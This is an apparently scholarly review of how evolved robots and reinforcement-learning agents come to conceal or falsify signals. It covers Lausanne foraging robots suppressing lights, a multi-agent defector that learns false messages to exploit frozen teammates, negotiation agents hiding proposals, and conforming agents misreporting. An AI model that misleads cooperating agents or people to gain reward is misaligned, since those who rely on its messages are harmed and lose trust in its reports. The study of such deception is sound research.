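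Yammanuru and colleagues build the conflict into their planner by giving each observer a motive between −1 and 1. The planner scores a route by how early and confidently friendly observers can identify the goal, and by how poorly hostile ones can. If the two kinds of observer watch different areas, the agent can show its goal in one and disguise it in the other. Where the areas overlap, any movement that informs friendly observers also informs hostile ones, so the route has to balance showing the goal against hiding it.

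*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) extends Aumann and Maschler's theory to an informed player with two opponents who can each watch both games. Pahl's example is a country that wants to conceal the size of its arsenal from one rival and reveal it to another. Suppose the informed player plays the hiding game described earlier against one opponent and the same game with reversed signs against the other, with the same state in both. If neither opponent could see the other game, the player would earn 1/4 by hiding the state in the first game and 0 by revealing it in the second, for a total of 1/4. When both opponents see both games, hiding earns 1/4 in the first and loses 1/4 in the second, for a total of 0. Revealing the state, fully or partially, also yields 0.

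That is only what the informed player can guarantee if its opponents try to minimise its payoff. Pahl finds conditions under which some equilibria give it as much as it could earn from two separate games, without signalling in normal play. In some games, though, no equilibrium gives it that much.

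## Robots that evolve to mislead and to suppress signals

A robot that stays beside food reveals the food's location to any robot that can see it. Researchers in Lausanne used this to study how concealment can arise from competition. They gave simulated robots a light that other robots could see, and selected them only for how well they fed, not for how they used the light.

### The foraging arena

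Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. Food lay near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Each one-minute trial had 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step it spent at the food and lost one for every step at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

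Each robot had a ring that it could light up blue without penalty and a camera that detected red and blue light in four directions. A very simple neural network controlled the robot. It computed three weighted sums of the sensor readings, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for the light, which came on if its sum was above zero. A strongly negative weight on the food sensor could therefore be enough to keep the light off while the robot was feeding. The network's only memory was a trace of having touched food or poison, which halved about every 0.7 seconds.

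Each robot's genome set its weights, and the robot did not learn during its lifetime. In each generation, a program scored 1,000 robots in 100 groups, kept the genomes of a fifth of the robots, and recombined and mutated these to produce the next generation. Floreano and colleagues ran every version of the experiment 20 times for 500 generations, starting from new random genomes each time. They also loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

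### When lights help and when they hurt

Floreano and colleagues varied whether each group consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots. They also varied whether the program chose the 200 best individuals or all the robots in the 20 best groups as parents of the next generation.

| Group members | Selection | Where robots tended to light up | Performance compared with groups without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
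| Clones | Best groups | Near food (12 replicates) or near poison (8) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis on these experiments, puts the gains at 7% to 17% and the loss at 4.7%.

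Where lights helped, robots generally approached those that marked food and avoided those that marked poison. Among clones selected by group, populations that marked food scored about 30% higher than those that marked poison, yet no poison-marking population switched in the last 200 generations. The poorer code persisted because a robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have done worse. In the two other cooperative treatments, robots at the poison lit up only about a fifth of the time, compared with 82% among clones selected by group. Four replicates switched from these weaker codes to food signals. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, likewise found that chance events can lead separate populations to signal differently.

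Unrelated robots selected as individuals had a reason to keep others away from the food, and in all 20 replicates they tended to light up far from it. In 17 of those replicates the other robots still approached the light, although they would be expected to learn to avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction dates from the early generations, when robots lit up at random. As robots became better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, and their lights made that area the brightest in the arena. Robots that approached blue light were then more likely to find food. Robots could later have evolved to light up away from the food, exploiting this attraction to reduce competition at the food.

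Approaching the light can still help a robot find food after robots begin to light up less often there, because they spend more time at the food than at the poison. Suppose robots spend 30% of their time at the food and 2% at the poison. If they light up half the time everywhere, the food is 15 times as bright as the poison. If they cut their lighting at the food to 12% of the time but leave it unchanged at the poison, the food is still 3.6 times as bright.

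### From cue to suppressed signal

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation using only unrelated robots selected as individuals. They first made the robots light up at random, with a probability of one half at each step. From the third generation on, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena, and after the ninth, robots were consistently attracted to blue light. The light was a cue here, because the robots could not control when they lit up.

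To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quadrants and ranked them by the amount of blue light. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. If H is the entropy of these four frequencies, the information index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the ranked quadrants, and 1 if it is always in the same one. It would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

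They then let the lighting evolve along with everything else.

| Generation | What happened when lighting could evolve |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Robots lit up about half the time everywhere |
| 16 | Information peaked at 0.12 |
| 16 to 46 | Information fell sharply |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stopped rising |
| 36 to 200 | Attraction declined |
| After 52 | Robots lit up less near the food than near the poison |

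Selection had turned the cue into a signal, meaning that the light's effect on other robots now influenced when robots evolved to emit it. The receivers adapted more slowly, and their attraction to the light kept growing for about 20 generations after the light had begun to carry less information.

*Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) offers some support for the idea that the cue came first. Its simulated agents also looked for food and carried lights, but only agents with identical strategies could see each other's lights, which removed any incentive to mislead. Communication never arose when agents initially tended neither to light up at food nor to approach lights. It arose more easily when they already tended to light up at food than when they already tended to approach lights. That difference disappeared when Blythe and Scott-Phillips cancelled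 out the benefit agents get from moving around even without signals.

### Why some information remained

The lights never became completely uninformative. Mitri and colleagues placed each robot near a stationary, lit one and measured attraction as the share of tests in which it moved closer minus the share in which it moved away. From generation 36 to generation 500, the score stayed above zero but averaged only 0.06, compared with 0.2 in the random-light experiment.

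They explain this as a feedback between senders and receivers. When robots are strongly attracted to blue light, a robot that lights up at the food draws a crowd and loses points, so selection against lighting up there is strong. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less. Lighting up at the food then loses a robot fewer points, and selection against it weakens. Eventually selection is just strong enough to remove the signallers that mutation keeps producing.

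A simplified calculation shows that this feedback can keep many more robots signalling. Let x be the share of robots that light up at the food, μ the share of hiders that mutation turns into signallers in each generation, and s the disadvantage of signalling. Selection removes signallers at the rate sx(1 − x), and mutation adds them at the rate μ(1 − x). These rates balance when x = μ/s. If μ is 0.001 and s is always 0.1, 1% of robots signal. If s instead shrinks in proportion to x, so that s = 0.1x, the rates balance when x² = μ/0.1, and 10% of robots signal.

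The direct evidence for the feedback is modest. Across generations, selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when attraction to the light was stronger, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 replicates. The balance also may not have been permanent. Mitri and colleagues report that the amount of information stabilized after 50 to 100 generations, but in the earlier experiment by Floreano and colleagues, attraction to the light was still declining over the last 200 generations.

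Mitri and colleagues also tested the role of mutation by making both mutation and recombination a hundred times rarer from generation 250 onward. In the simplified model, a hundredfold cut in mutation would reduce signalling tenfold. But the robots lit up near the food only a third less often, 8% of the time instead of 12%. Neither the information in the lights nor the robots' attraction to them fell detectably. Mitri and colleagues point out that with fewer harmful mutations the robots became better foragers and crowded more densely around the food, so their lights still marked it even though they were lit less often.

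The replicates may also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. Their standard deviation rose from 10 to 24 percentage points, as it would if robots in two of the 20 populations lit up 80% of the time at the food and robots in the others never did. Some populations may have kept signalling because too few new mutations arose to replace it. The test therefore supports the claim that mutation maintains some of the signalling, but it doesn't show that mutation determines how much information remains.

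### A population without a typical robot

At the normal mutation rate, robots differed widely even after 500 generations. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. They also varied in their response to blue light, which repelled 32.6% of them, while another 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Mitri and colleagues attribute this variety to weak selection. When neither lighting up nor responding to lights makes much difference to a robot's score, many strategies can survive.

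In the thesis, Mitri uses this variation to explain why groups with lights did worse than groups without them. On a performance scale from −1 to 1, robots with the best level of attraction averaged 0.29. The 97.7% of robots with moderate responses did not perform significantly worse than that, but the other 2.3%, which were strongly attracted or strongly repelled, averaged only 0.01. These extreme robots explain less than half of the 4.7% loss, because they would have lowered the population's average by only about 2% if the moderate robots had all averaged 0.29. The rest may come from losses among the moderate robots that were too small for the statistical test to detect.

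### Relatives, strangers and robots that can't see the light

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, studied groups of clones, groups of strangers, and levels of relatedness in between. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. Each group had eight robots. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, 42 of the 56 possible sender-receiver pairs are clones, so relatedness is 0.75. Only six robots could fit at the food, and the program always selected the best individuals. The researchers ran 30 replicates at each of five levels of relatedness.

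The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the food (a correlation of 0.58) and the better they performed (0.64), though performance stopped improving at a relatedness of 0.75. A robot that draws its clones to food helps copies of its own genes, which can make up for the points it loses. A selection experiment with bacteria, *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (2015), similarly found that chemical signalling declined as relatedness fell.

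The total amount of light did not depend significantly on relatedness, but related robots lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere. Populations that used more light performed better among clones (a correlation of 0.88) but worse among unrelated robots (−0.49). Counting signals alone would therefore reveal little about how honest they were.

Mitri and colleagues also evolved robots that could not see blue light, so their lights could still evolve but could not affect other robots. Among unrelated robots, the lights of these blind populations indicated the food more reliably than those of sighted populations, and the blind robots also performed better. This is the strongest evidence that robots suppressed their signals because others responded to them. If the lights had become uninformative for some other reason, such as random mutation, the blind populations' lights should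 have become uninformative too.

### Did the robots deceive one another?

Floreano and colleagues called lighting up away from the food a deceptive strategy, and a popular account in Discover went further with the headline *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*. Mitri revised this description in a thesis, concluding that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals.

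The later evidence mostly supports concealment. Mitri and colleagues describe a general fall in lighting that was steepest near the food, whereas luring rivals away would require more light elsewhere. The information index was also low. Like mutual information, it would have been high if robots had reliably lit up in the wrong places. Robots that followed the lights were still slightly more likely to approach the food than to be led away from it.

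Individual lights could still mislead other robots, which waste time when they approach a light far from the food. Under Fallis and Lewis's definition, this is deception only if the sender keeps lighting up there because it gains from doing so. The experiments don't establish that, because the lights away from food could be left over from the random behaviour of the first generations.

The robots' networks are far too simple to represent what another robot believes, but the blind populations provide a rough evolutionary version of the test of intent based on Ward and colleagues' definition. When receivers could not respond to the lights, the robots evolved to use them differently. Signals were therefore suppressed because of their effect on receivers, although this happened through selection over many generations and no robot planned it.

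### What carries over to other learners

The feedback should also occur in reinforcement learning if concealment benefits the signaller only because others respond to the signal, and if they respond less as it becomes less informative. Exploration would take the place of mutation. Suppose a Q-learner uses the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1 to decide whether to light up at food. If lighting up lowers its expected reward by 0.3 points, it will do so about 5% of the time. If receivers respond less and the loss shrinks to 0.05, it will light up about 38% of the time, which makes the light worth following again. The two sides should settle somewhere in between. This leak of information doesn't depend on strategies continuing to cycle, but it could disappear if the learner gradually stopped exploring.

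The argument also depends on signalling carrying no penalty. In the foraging simulation of *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (2016), agents use energy to signal, so silent agents have an advantage even when no others are listening. When the experimenters altered five agents so that they never signalled, the silent descendants of those five gradually replaced the signallers, and the population stopped clustering. In their study of relatedness, Mitri and colleagues tried a small penalty of 0.04 points for each step with the light on, and found much the same relationship between relatedness and reliability as without it. However, their measure of reliability leaves out moments when a robot sees no blue light, so it can't show whether the penalty made unrelated robots signal less often.

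The layout of the food also matters. The Lausanne robots all competed for one food patch with too little room, so each new arrival could crowd out another robot. In *Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (2011), a stable number of signallers could persist even though signalling put them at a disadvantage, as long as there were enough of them at the start. Mitri suggests testing several food patches, where robots might seek out moderately bright areas because the brightest would already be full. The effect on honesty is hard to predict, because light could then indicate crowding as well as food.

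More capable agents could change the outcome in other ways. The robots could not recognise one another or remember a false signal for more than a few seconds, so none could build a reputation or respond only to robots that had been reliable. An agent with more memory could do both, but it might also learn to mislead only when it was unlikely to be caught.

An agent that suppresses one channel may still reveal information through another. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) paired a sender that could detect food with a receiver that could not. Both benefited if the receiver found the food. The sender could vary the strength of a signal in their shared nest, but none of the 40 populations evolved to communicate this way. Receivers mostly relied on when the signal began, which depended on how long the sender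 took to return from the food. Shifting this time reduced performance in 38 populations. An agent with a reason to hide the food's location would therefore have to disguise its timing too, and an experimenter who measured only signal strength would have missed the communication.

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments with competing robots. The two later studies in Lausanne reproduced the main result, one with smaller groups and more replicates, but they used the same kind of robot and arena. The closest parallel is a study of helping, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016). Simulated robots paired with clones evolved to help them often, while those paired with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by chance. Like the robots that kept their lights off at the food, the robots with unrelated partners had evolved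 to avoid giving a benefit they would otherwise have given by accident.

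## Neural network agents that falsify or withhold messages

The Lausanne robots could only switch a light on or off, but agents with larger neural networks can send one another long lists of numbers, which gives them far more ways to report something false. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team of agents to share what they saw, then retrained one member to pursue only its own reward. That agent learned to send messages that misled its teammates, although its reward included no term for messages.

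### A team that shares what it sees

In the main task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which obstacles block about 40% of the cells. An agent earns 1 point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. It can see nearby obstacles and the nearby cells it has visited, but not where its teammates have been. Without messages, it may waste time in cells that a teammate has already visited.

Each agent's network turns the agent's observation into a list of numbers and sends the list to every agent within range. A graph neural network merges these lists and passes the result along the links between agents over several rounds. The last part of each agent's network converts the combined information into probabilities for the agent's next move. All six agents start with the same weights, which were trained to raise the team's total reward.

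Every step from one agent's observation to another agent's move probabilities is a smooth calculation, so the training program can work out how a small change in a message would change what the receivers do. This makes the channel differentiable. Garrido-Merchán lists a costless differentiable channel as the reinforcement learning counterpart of cheap talk. The match isn't exact, because a sender in a cheap talk game can only observe how receivers respond, while training through a differentiable channel also uses the inner workings of the receivers' networks.

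### How a selfish reward reaches the messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the team for 20 million steps. They then gave one agent, the defector, its own set of weights and trained it for another 40 million steps while the other five stayed fixed. The defector's weights moved in the direction

gₙ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ(s) ]

Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ when the agents' observations are z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the defector's weights. The advantage Aₙ(s) measures how much better the defector did than expected. The sum has a term for every agent's action, whereas the policy gradient for a defector that learned only from its own moves would have just the term for its own action. If the defector does better than expected after a teammate's move, the update changes the defector's messages to make that move more likely.

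Suppose a teammate turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is one number in the message. At m = 0 this probability is 50%. Let the defector's advantage be +1 after a left turn, which leaves the unvisited cells on the right to the defector, and −1 after a right turn. The teammate's contribution to the gradient with respect to m is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, which is positive, so training raises m. If the team had been using high values of m to report unvisited cells on the left, the defector will learn to report such cells whether or not they exist.

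### What the defector gained

Blumenkamp and Prorok repeated the experiment with two other tasks. In split coverage, six agents start in the left half of the grid and earn points only for new cells in the right half, which they enter through a single gap. In path planning, 16 agents move around a small grid laid out like a warehouse. Each agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at its own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The table lists the average return per agent, first for the team and then for the defector.

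| Condition | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Defector that can't send messages | 58.6 / 45.5 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 28.0 / 17.8 |
| Defector that sends messages | 45.6 / 103.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 8.9 / 37.7 |
| After the team retrains | 60.8 / 32.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

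In the coverage task, the defector earned 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without them. Its teammates earned 67.1 in the cooperative team, 58.6 alongside a defector that couldn't send messages, and 45.6 alongside one that could, so the messages caused only part of the drop. The 67.1 seems to be an average over five agents, not six, since in the split task six agents averaging 52.9 would have earned 317 points from an area of at most 288 cells.

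The fairest comparison is therefore between a defector that can send messages and one that cannot. With messages, the defector scored 58 points more and its five teammates scored 13 fewer each, or 65 altogether. The group's total hardly changed (332 points with messages and 339 without), so the messages mostly shifted cells from the team to the defector. Messages did much more harm in path planning, where the defector gained about 20 points while its 15 teammates lost about 19 each, or 287 in total.

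Messages had raised the cooperative coverage team's average by only 4 points, but they let a defector take 13 points from each member.

### Evidence that the messages were false

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 samples from cooperative agents and scored the reconstructions by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

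| Task | Cooperative agents' messages | Defector's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Split coverage | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Path planning | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The defector and its teammates can't have switched to a new code together, because the receivers were frozen and still interpreted messages the old way. A low score could still mean only that the defector's messages were meaningless to the decoder. But the reconstructed images suggest false reports, because they show covered areas that don't match the defector's own and, in path planning, a goal that isn't its real one.

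Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained a decoder to recover each agent's estimate of the area covered by the whole team from its network's internal state after merging the messages. When the defector could send messages, the precision of the cooperative agents' estimates fell from 0.84 to 0.38 in one set of tests and from 0.93 to 0.42 in another. This is stronger evidence of deception than the content of the messages, because it shows their effect on the receivers. The defector's messages made the receivers' information less accurate, and training reinforced those messages because they increased the defector's reward, so they fit Fallis and Lewis's definition of deception.

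In a control experiment, Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition by putting the defector in one half of a divided grid and its teammates in the other, while still letting messages pass between them. The defector's ability to send messages then made no difference to any agent's return. When the defector and its teammates shared the same half, messages again gave the defector a large advantage. Selfish training therefore harmed the others only when the agents competed for the same cells. The returns don't show that the defector stayed honest in the divided grid, because nothing there rewarded it for keeping its messages accurate, and they could have become inaccurate without affecting anyone.

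### How far frozen receivers explain the result

The defector's teammates had trained only with honest partners and couldn't adapt while it learned to mislead them. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let them resume training, their average score in the coverage task rose from 45.6 to 60.8, and the defector's fell from 103.7 to 32.9, below the 45.5 it had earned when it couldn't send messages. The same reversal occurred in the other two tasks, so the defector's large gains depended on teammates that couldn't adapt.

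The recovery has a similar weakness, because the team seems to have retrained against a defector that had stopped learning. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave simultaneous training to future work. Their results show that each side can beat a fixed opponent, but not what would happen if both kept learning.

The defector had another advantage in that its training used the gradient through its teammates' networks, which real competitors would seldom have. Noukhovitch and colleagues rejected a training method for their own competing agents because they considered it unfair to pass the receiver's gradient to the sender. The defector also trained for twice as long as the team in the coverage task, and for 15 million steps against the team's 2 million in the split task.

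The experiment shows that ordinary competition can teach an agent to send false messages to receivers that trust it. Its setting also resembles real use, since engineers often stop training a system before deploying it. A team of deployed robots with fixed weights would be as vulnerable as the team in the experiment if someone replaced a member with a selfish agent that could keep learning.

### A negotiation in which one side goes quiet

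Agents can also protect an advantage by sending nothing useful. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of three kinds of item, with up to five of each. Each agent has private values for the items, from 0 to 10. The agents take turns proposing a split, starting with agent A, and the game ends when one accepts the other's latest proposal. If time runs out before they agree, or the accepted proposal is impossible, both get nothing.

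The agents' interests conflict only partly. Suppose the pool contains four apples, two pears and one melon. Agent A values each apple at 1 point, each pear at 2 and the melon at 6, while agent B values them at 3, 1 and 2. If A takes everything, it earns 14 points and B earns 0. If B takes the apples and A takes the rest, A earns 10 and B earns 12. The second split raises their combined score from 14 to 22, but A loses 4 points by agreeing to it.

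Cao and colleagues let the agents see each other's proposals in some versions of the game and hid them in others, where an agent had to accept or refuse without knowing what was on offer. Some versions also had a cheap-talk channel, on which the agents sent strings of symbols with no built-in meaning. Selfish agents negotiated fairly when they could see each other's proposals, but they failed to use the cheap-talk channel effectively. Agents that shared their rewards did learn to use it. Cao and colleagues suggested that selfish agents might need to play repeatedly with the same partner before they would communicate.

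Noukhovitch and colleagues tried to reproduce the experiment and came to a different explanation. When proposals were hidden and the agents had no other channel, A took nearly everything. B learned to accept whatever A proposed, presumably because refusing a proposal it couldn't see risked ending with nothing. Adding the cheap-talk channel changed almost nothing. When the agents could see each other's proposals, they divided the items nearly evenly, with A slightly ahead, so A did best when B knew nothing about its proposals.

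To test whether the agents were simply unable to invent a language, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a mask that let an agent show or hide its proposal for each of the three kinds of item. The mask had eight settings, compared with more than 1.7 million possible messages in the original channel, which allowed strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. An agent could reveal its whole proposal by showing all three parts.

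The returns stayed the same. A learned to mask every part of its proposals, while B tended to leave its own visible. This didn't help B, because A had no reason to act on what it saw.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how the game ended. Instead of simply accepting a proposal, an agent had to make the same proposal its opponent had just made. With up to five of each item there are 216 possible proposals, so an agent guessing at random would rarely match one it couldn't see. Both agents now did badly without communication, and A lost its advantage. Both earned more with the cheap-talk channel, although training remained somewhat unstable and they still wasted much of the available value.

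### Learned silence and failure to learn

The mask experiment is good evidence that A learned to be silent. Both agents learned by the same method and had the same simple mask, so a general failure of training should have affected both, but only the agent that benefited from secrecy hid its proposals. A also stopped hiding them once secrecy no longer helped it, even though it then had to communicate through arbitrary symbols, a harder channel.

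The changed ending is weaker evidence by itself. It removed A's reason to hide, but it also made messages far more useful to both agents, which would have given them a stronger learning signal. An agent that had merely struggled to learn to use the channel might have improved too. Learned silence is the better explanation because of the mask results.

That explanation may not apply to the original experiment. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original team for several weeks but could not reproduce the cheap-talk result. In the original runs, B dominated without communication, and adding the cheap-talk channel made the split fairly even but unstable. If B had been protecting its advantage by staying silent, it should have kept that advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider their own result more plausible, since it is hard to see why a channel the agents could not use effectively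 would have made the division fairer.

An agent may also stay silent because it has nothing to gain or lose by communicating. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that don't compete but don't share rewards either. Instead of letting rewards shape the messages, they trained each agent's messages to maximise

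J = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

Here xᵢ is what agent i observes, mᵢ is its own message and m is all the agents' messages. The first term is high when a decoder can recover the agent's observation from the messages. The second term penalises differences between the agent's messaging rule, Q, and a fixed distribution. In these experiments, that distribution gave every message equal probability. The reward affects how agents act on messages, but not which messages they send.

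Agents trained this way established communication even when it brought the sender no direct benefit, and they outperformed agents that learned their messages from reward. This suggests that the reward-trained agents struggled at least partly because they lacked an incentive to communicate. An agent trained on this objective would inform a competitor as readily as a partner, so the method doesn't show how to make rivals honest. In the negotiation game, such an agent would have given away A's advantage.

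These causes of silence predict different results if experimenters make the channel easier to use or change the payoffs.

| Reason for silence | If the channel becomes very easy to use | If informing the receiver starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Silence pays | The sender hides everything | The sender starts to communicate |
| The sender gains nothing either way | The sender's use of the channel drifts | The sender starts to communicate |
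| The channel is too hard to learn | The sender starts to communicate | The channel may stay unused |

Agents with identical rewards can fail to learn to communicate, as they did in Eccles and colleagues' experiments. But in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, a Q-learning sender that started by babbling learned highly informative messages when its interests matched the receiver's. This sender had an ideal receiver, so its problem was easier than the one two learners face when both start out babbling.

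Agents can also learn to stay silent only when communicating is too risky. In *Strategic Communication under Threat*, La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025) trained a pursuer that has to communicate to find out where its target is. Each communication reveals the pursuer's own position, whatever the message contains, and makes the pursuer easier to attack, so it learns when the information is worth the risk. An experimenter who counted only how often the pursuer communicated could mistake its caution for a failure to use the channel.

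### False messages when every agent is learning

In much recent work on false messages in multi-agent learning, researchers add an attacker to the system. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) describes several examples, including attackers that learn what noise to add to a victim's messages. Such attackers show how vulnerable a team is, but because their designers chose disruption as the goal, they provide no evidence that a selfish team member would learn from its ordinary reward to send false messages.

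The card game Coup provides a more natural test. Players can claim to hold cards they don't have, and they are penalized only if an opponent challenges the claim. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the game to study how an agent learns to lie and whether splitting its reward into separate components can help suppress the lying. Because the rules fix the meaning of each claim, researchers can identify false ones by checking the player's cards, without a decoder. However, bluffing is part of normal play in Coup, so false claims are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a team that expects honesty.

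*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports false messages in populations of up to 1,000 agents that all learn at the same time. The agents try to identify a fact that is either 0 or 1. Some receive a noisy private hint, and at each step every agent either posts a guess that its neighbours can see or posts nothing. An agent earns 0.1 for a correct guess and loses 0.2 for a wrong one. It also earns 0.1 for each neighbour whose guess matches its own and loses 0.2 for each whose guess differs, with the total averaged over its neighbours. A weight α sets how much accuracy counts compared with conformity.

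Suppose α is 0.2, so that conformity makes up 80% of the reward, and an agent is certain that the answer is 1. If a share f of its neighbours guess 1 and the rest guess 0, the immediate reward for each choice is

- guess 1: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.3f − 0.2)
- guess 0: 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × (0.3(1 − f) − 0.2)
- post nothing: 0

The truthful guess earns more than silence only if over 58% of the neighbours already agree with it, while the false guess does so if over 83% of them are wrong. Otherwise, the agent does best to stay silent. The same reward can therefore produce honesty, concealment or misreporting, depending on what the neighbours do.

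Seier and colleagues checked for false guesses by training an extra output to predict the true answer from each agent's internal state, without changing the rest of its network. They counted an agent as lying if it posted the opposite of this prediction. A weight of 80% on conformity best matched data from part of the social network Bluesky. At that weight, large social media networks produced more lying agents and less accurate groups, while the smaller networks of Hadza hunter-gatherers were less affected. The count doesn't measure how strongly agents disagreed with their own guesses, so it may include some that leaned only slightly towards the answer they rejected.

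These results show that agents can learn to send false messages without frozen receivers or access to the receivers' networks. But the agents were not trying to mislead anyone. An agent would earn the same reward for copying its neighbours even if they ignored its guess and kept their own, so it fails Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intent. The experimenters also wrote the reward for conformity into the game.

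The source of the payoff affects how long false messages are likely to last. Blumenkamp and Prorok's defector profited only while its teammates acted on its messages, and it lost that profit when they retrained. A conforming agent's reward depends on what its neighbours post, so it would keep misreporting even if they stopped believing its messages. None of these newer studies trains a selfish agent and its team together in a task like the coverage game, so they don't show whether the defector could have kept any of its gains if its teammates had been learning at the same time.

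## How receivers learn to distrust, and what that does to signals

Receivers can learn to distrust a sender that misleads them. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, the misled team recovered once it could retrain, and the robots in the Lausanne experiment became less attracted to lights that had stopped marking food. But a sender can adapt to this distrust, and if its goals are opposed to the receiver's, neither has a reason to stop adapting.

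### Truth, belief and inversion

There are again two equally likely states, A and B, with two messages and two actions. The receiver earns 1 for matching its action to the state, but now the sender earns 1 only when the receiver chooses the wrong action. Suppose the sender starts by telling the truth, and the players then take turns switching to their best response.

| Step | Who changes | New rule | Receiver is right |
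|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receiver | Believes: a after m₁, b after m₂ | Always |
| 2 | Sender | Inverts the code: m₂ in state A, m₁ in state B | Never |
| 3 | Receiver | Inverts its reading: b after m₁, a after m₂ | Always |
| 4 | Sender | Returns to m₁ in state A, m₂ in state B | Never |

After step 4 the receiver goes back to believing the sender, and the cycle repeats. Each message carries a full bit, because the sender always uses a different message in each state. Yet the receiver is right only half the time over the whole cycle, which is no better than guessing.

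At equilibrium, the messages carry no information about the state. If the sender sent one message more often in state A, the receiver could use it to guess the state correctly more than half the time, and the sender could prevent this by sending the same message in both states.

Learners don't switch to their best response immediately, and some are very slow to lose trust. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe a learner that adds up the rewards each choice has earned and picks choices with probabilities proportional to these totals. Suppose a receiver's totals after m₁ start at 1 for each action, and action a then earns 1,000 rewards. If the sender now inverts its code, so that b earns the reward instead, the receiver will at first try b only about once in every thousand uses of m₁. On average, the sender would have to use m₁ about 8,500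 more times before the receiver became as likely to choose b as a.

The Q-learner described earlier, with a step size of 0.1, forgets much faster. Twenty unrewarded choices of action a would cut its estimated value from 1 to 0.12. At a temperature of 0.1, the receiver would then pick b almost a quarter of the time, even if it had never been rewarded for b.

### The cycle in whole populations

The replicator equation, under which strategies that earn more than average spread, describes the same chase as a gradual change in two populations:

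ẋᵢ = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) and ẏⱼ = yⱼ(ρⱼ − ρ̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of senders using strategy i, ẋᵢ is that share's rate of change, πᵢ is the strategy's average payoff against the current receivers, and π̄ is the average payoff of all senders. For receivers, y and ρ are the corresponding shares and payoffs.

Let x be the share of senders that tell the truth while the rest invert the code, and let y be the share of receivers that believe while the rest invert their reading. A truthful sender earns 1 − y and an inverting one earns y. A believing receiver earns x and an inverting one earns 1 − x. The equations become

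ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and ẏ = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The share of senders who tell the truth, x, falls whenever more than half of the receivers believe them, and the share of receivers who believe, y, rises whenever more than half of the senders tell the truth. Both shares therefore cycle around one half. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant, so the cycles neither grow nor shrink.

If the share of senders who tell the truth swings between 10% and 90%, the messages carry between 0 and 0.53 bits. They carry no information at the two moments in each cycle when that share is exactly half. Receivers' accuracy ranges from 30% to 70% and averages 50% over a full cycle.

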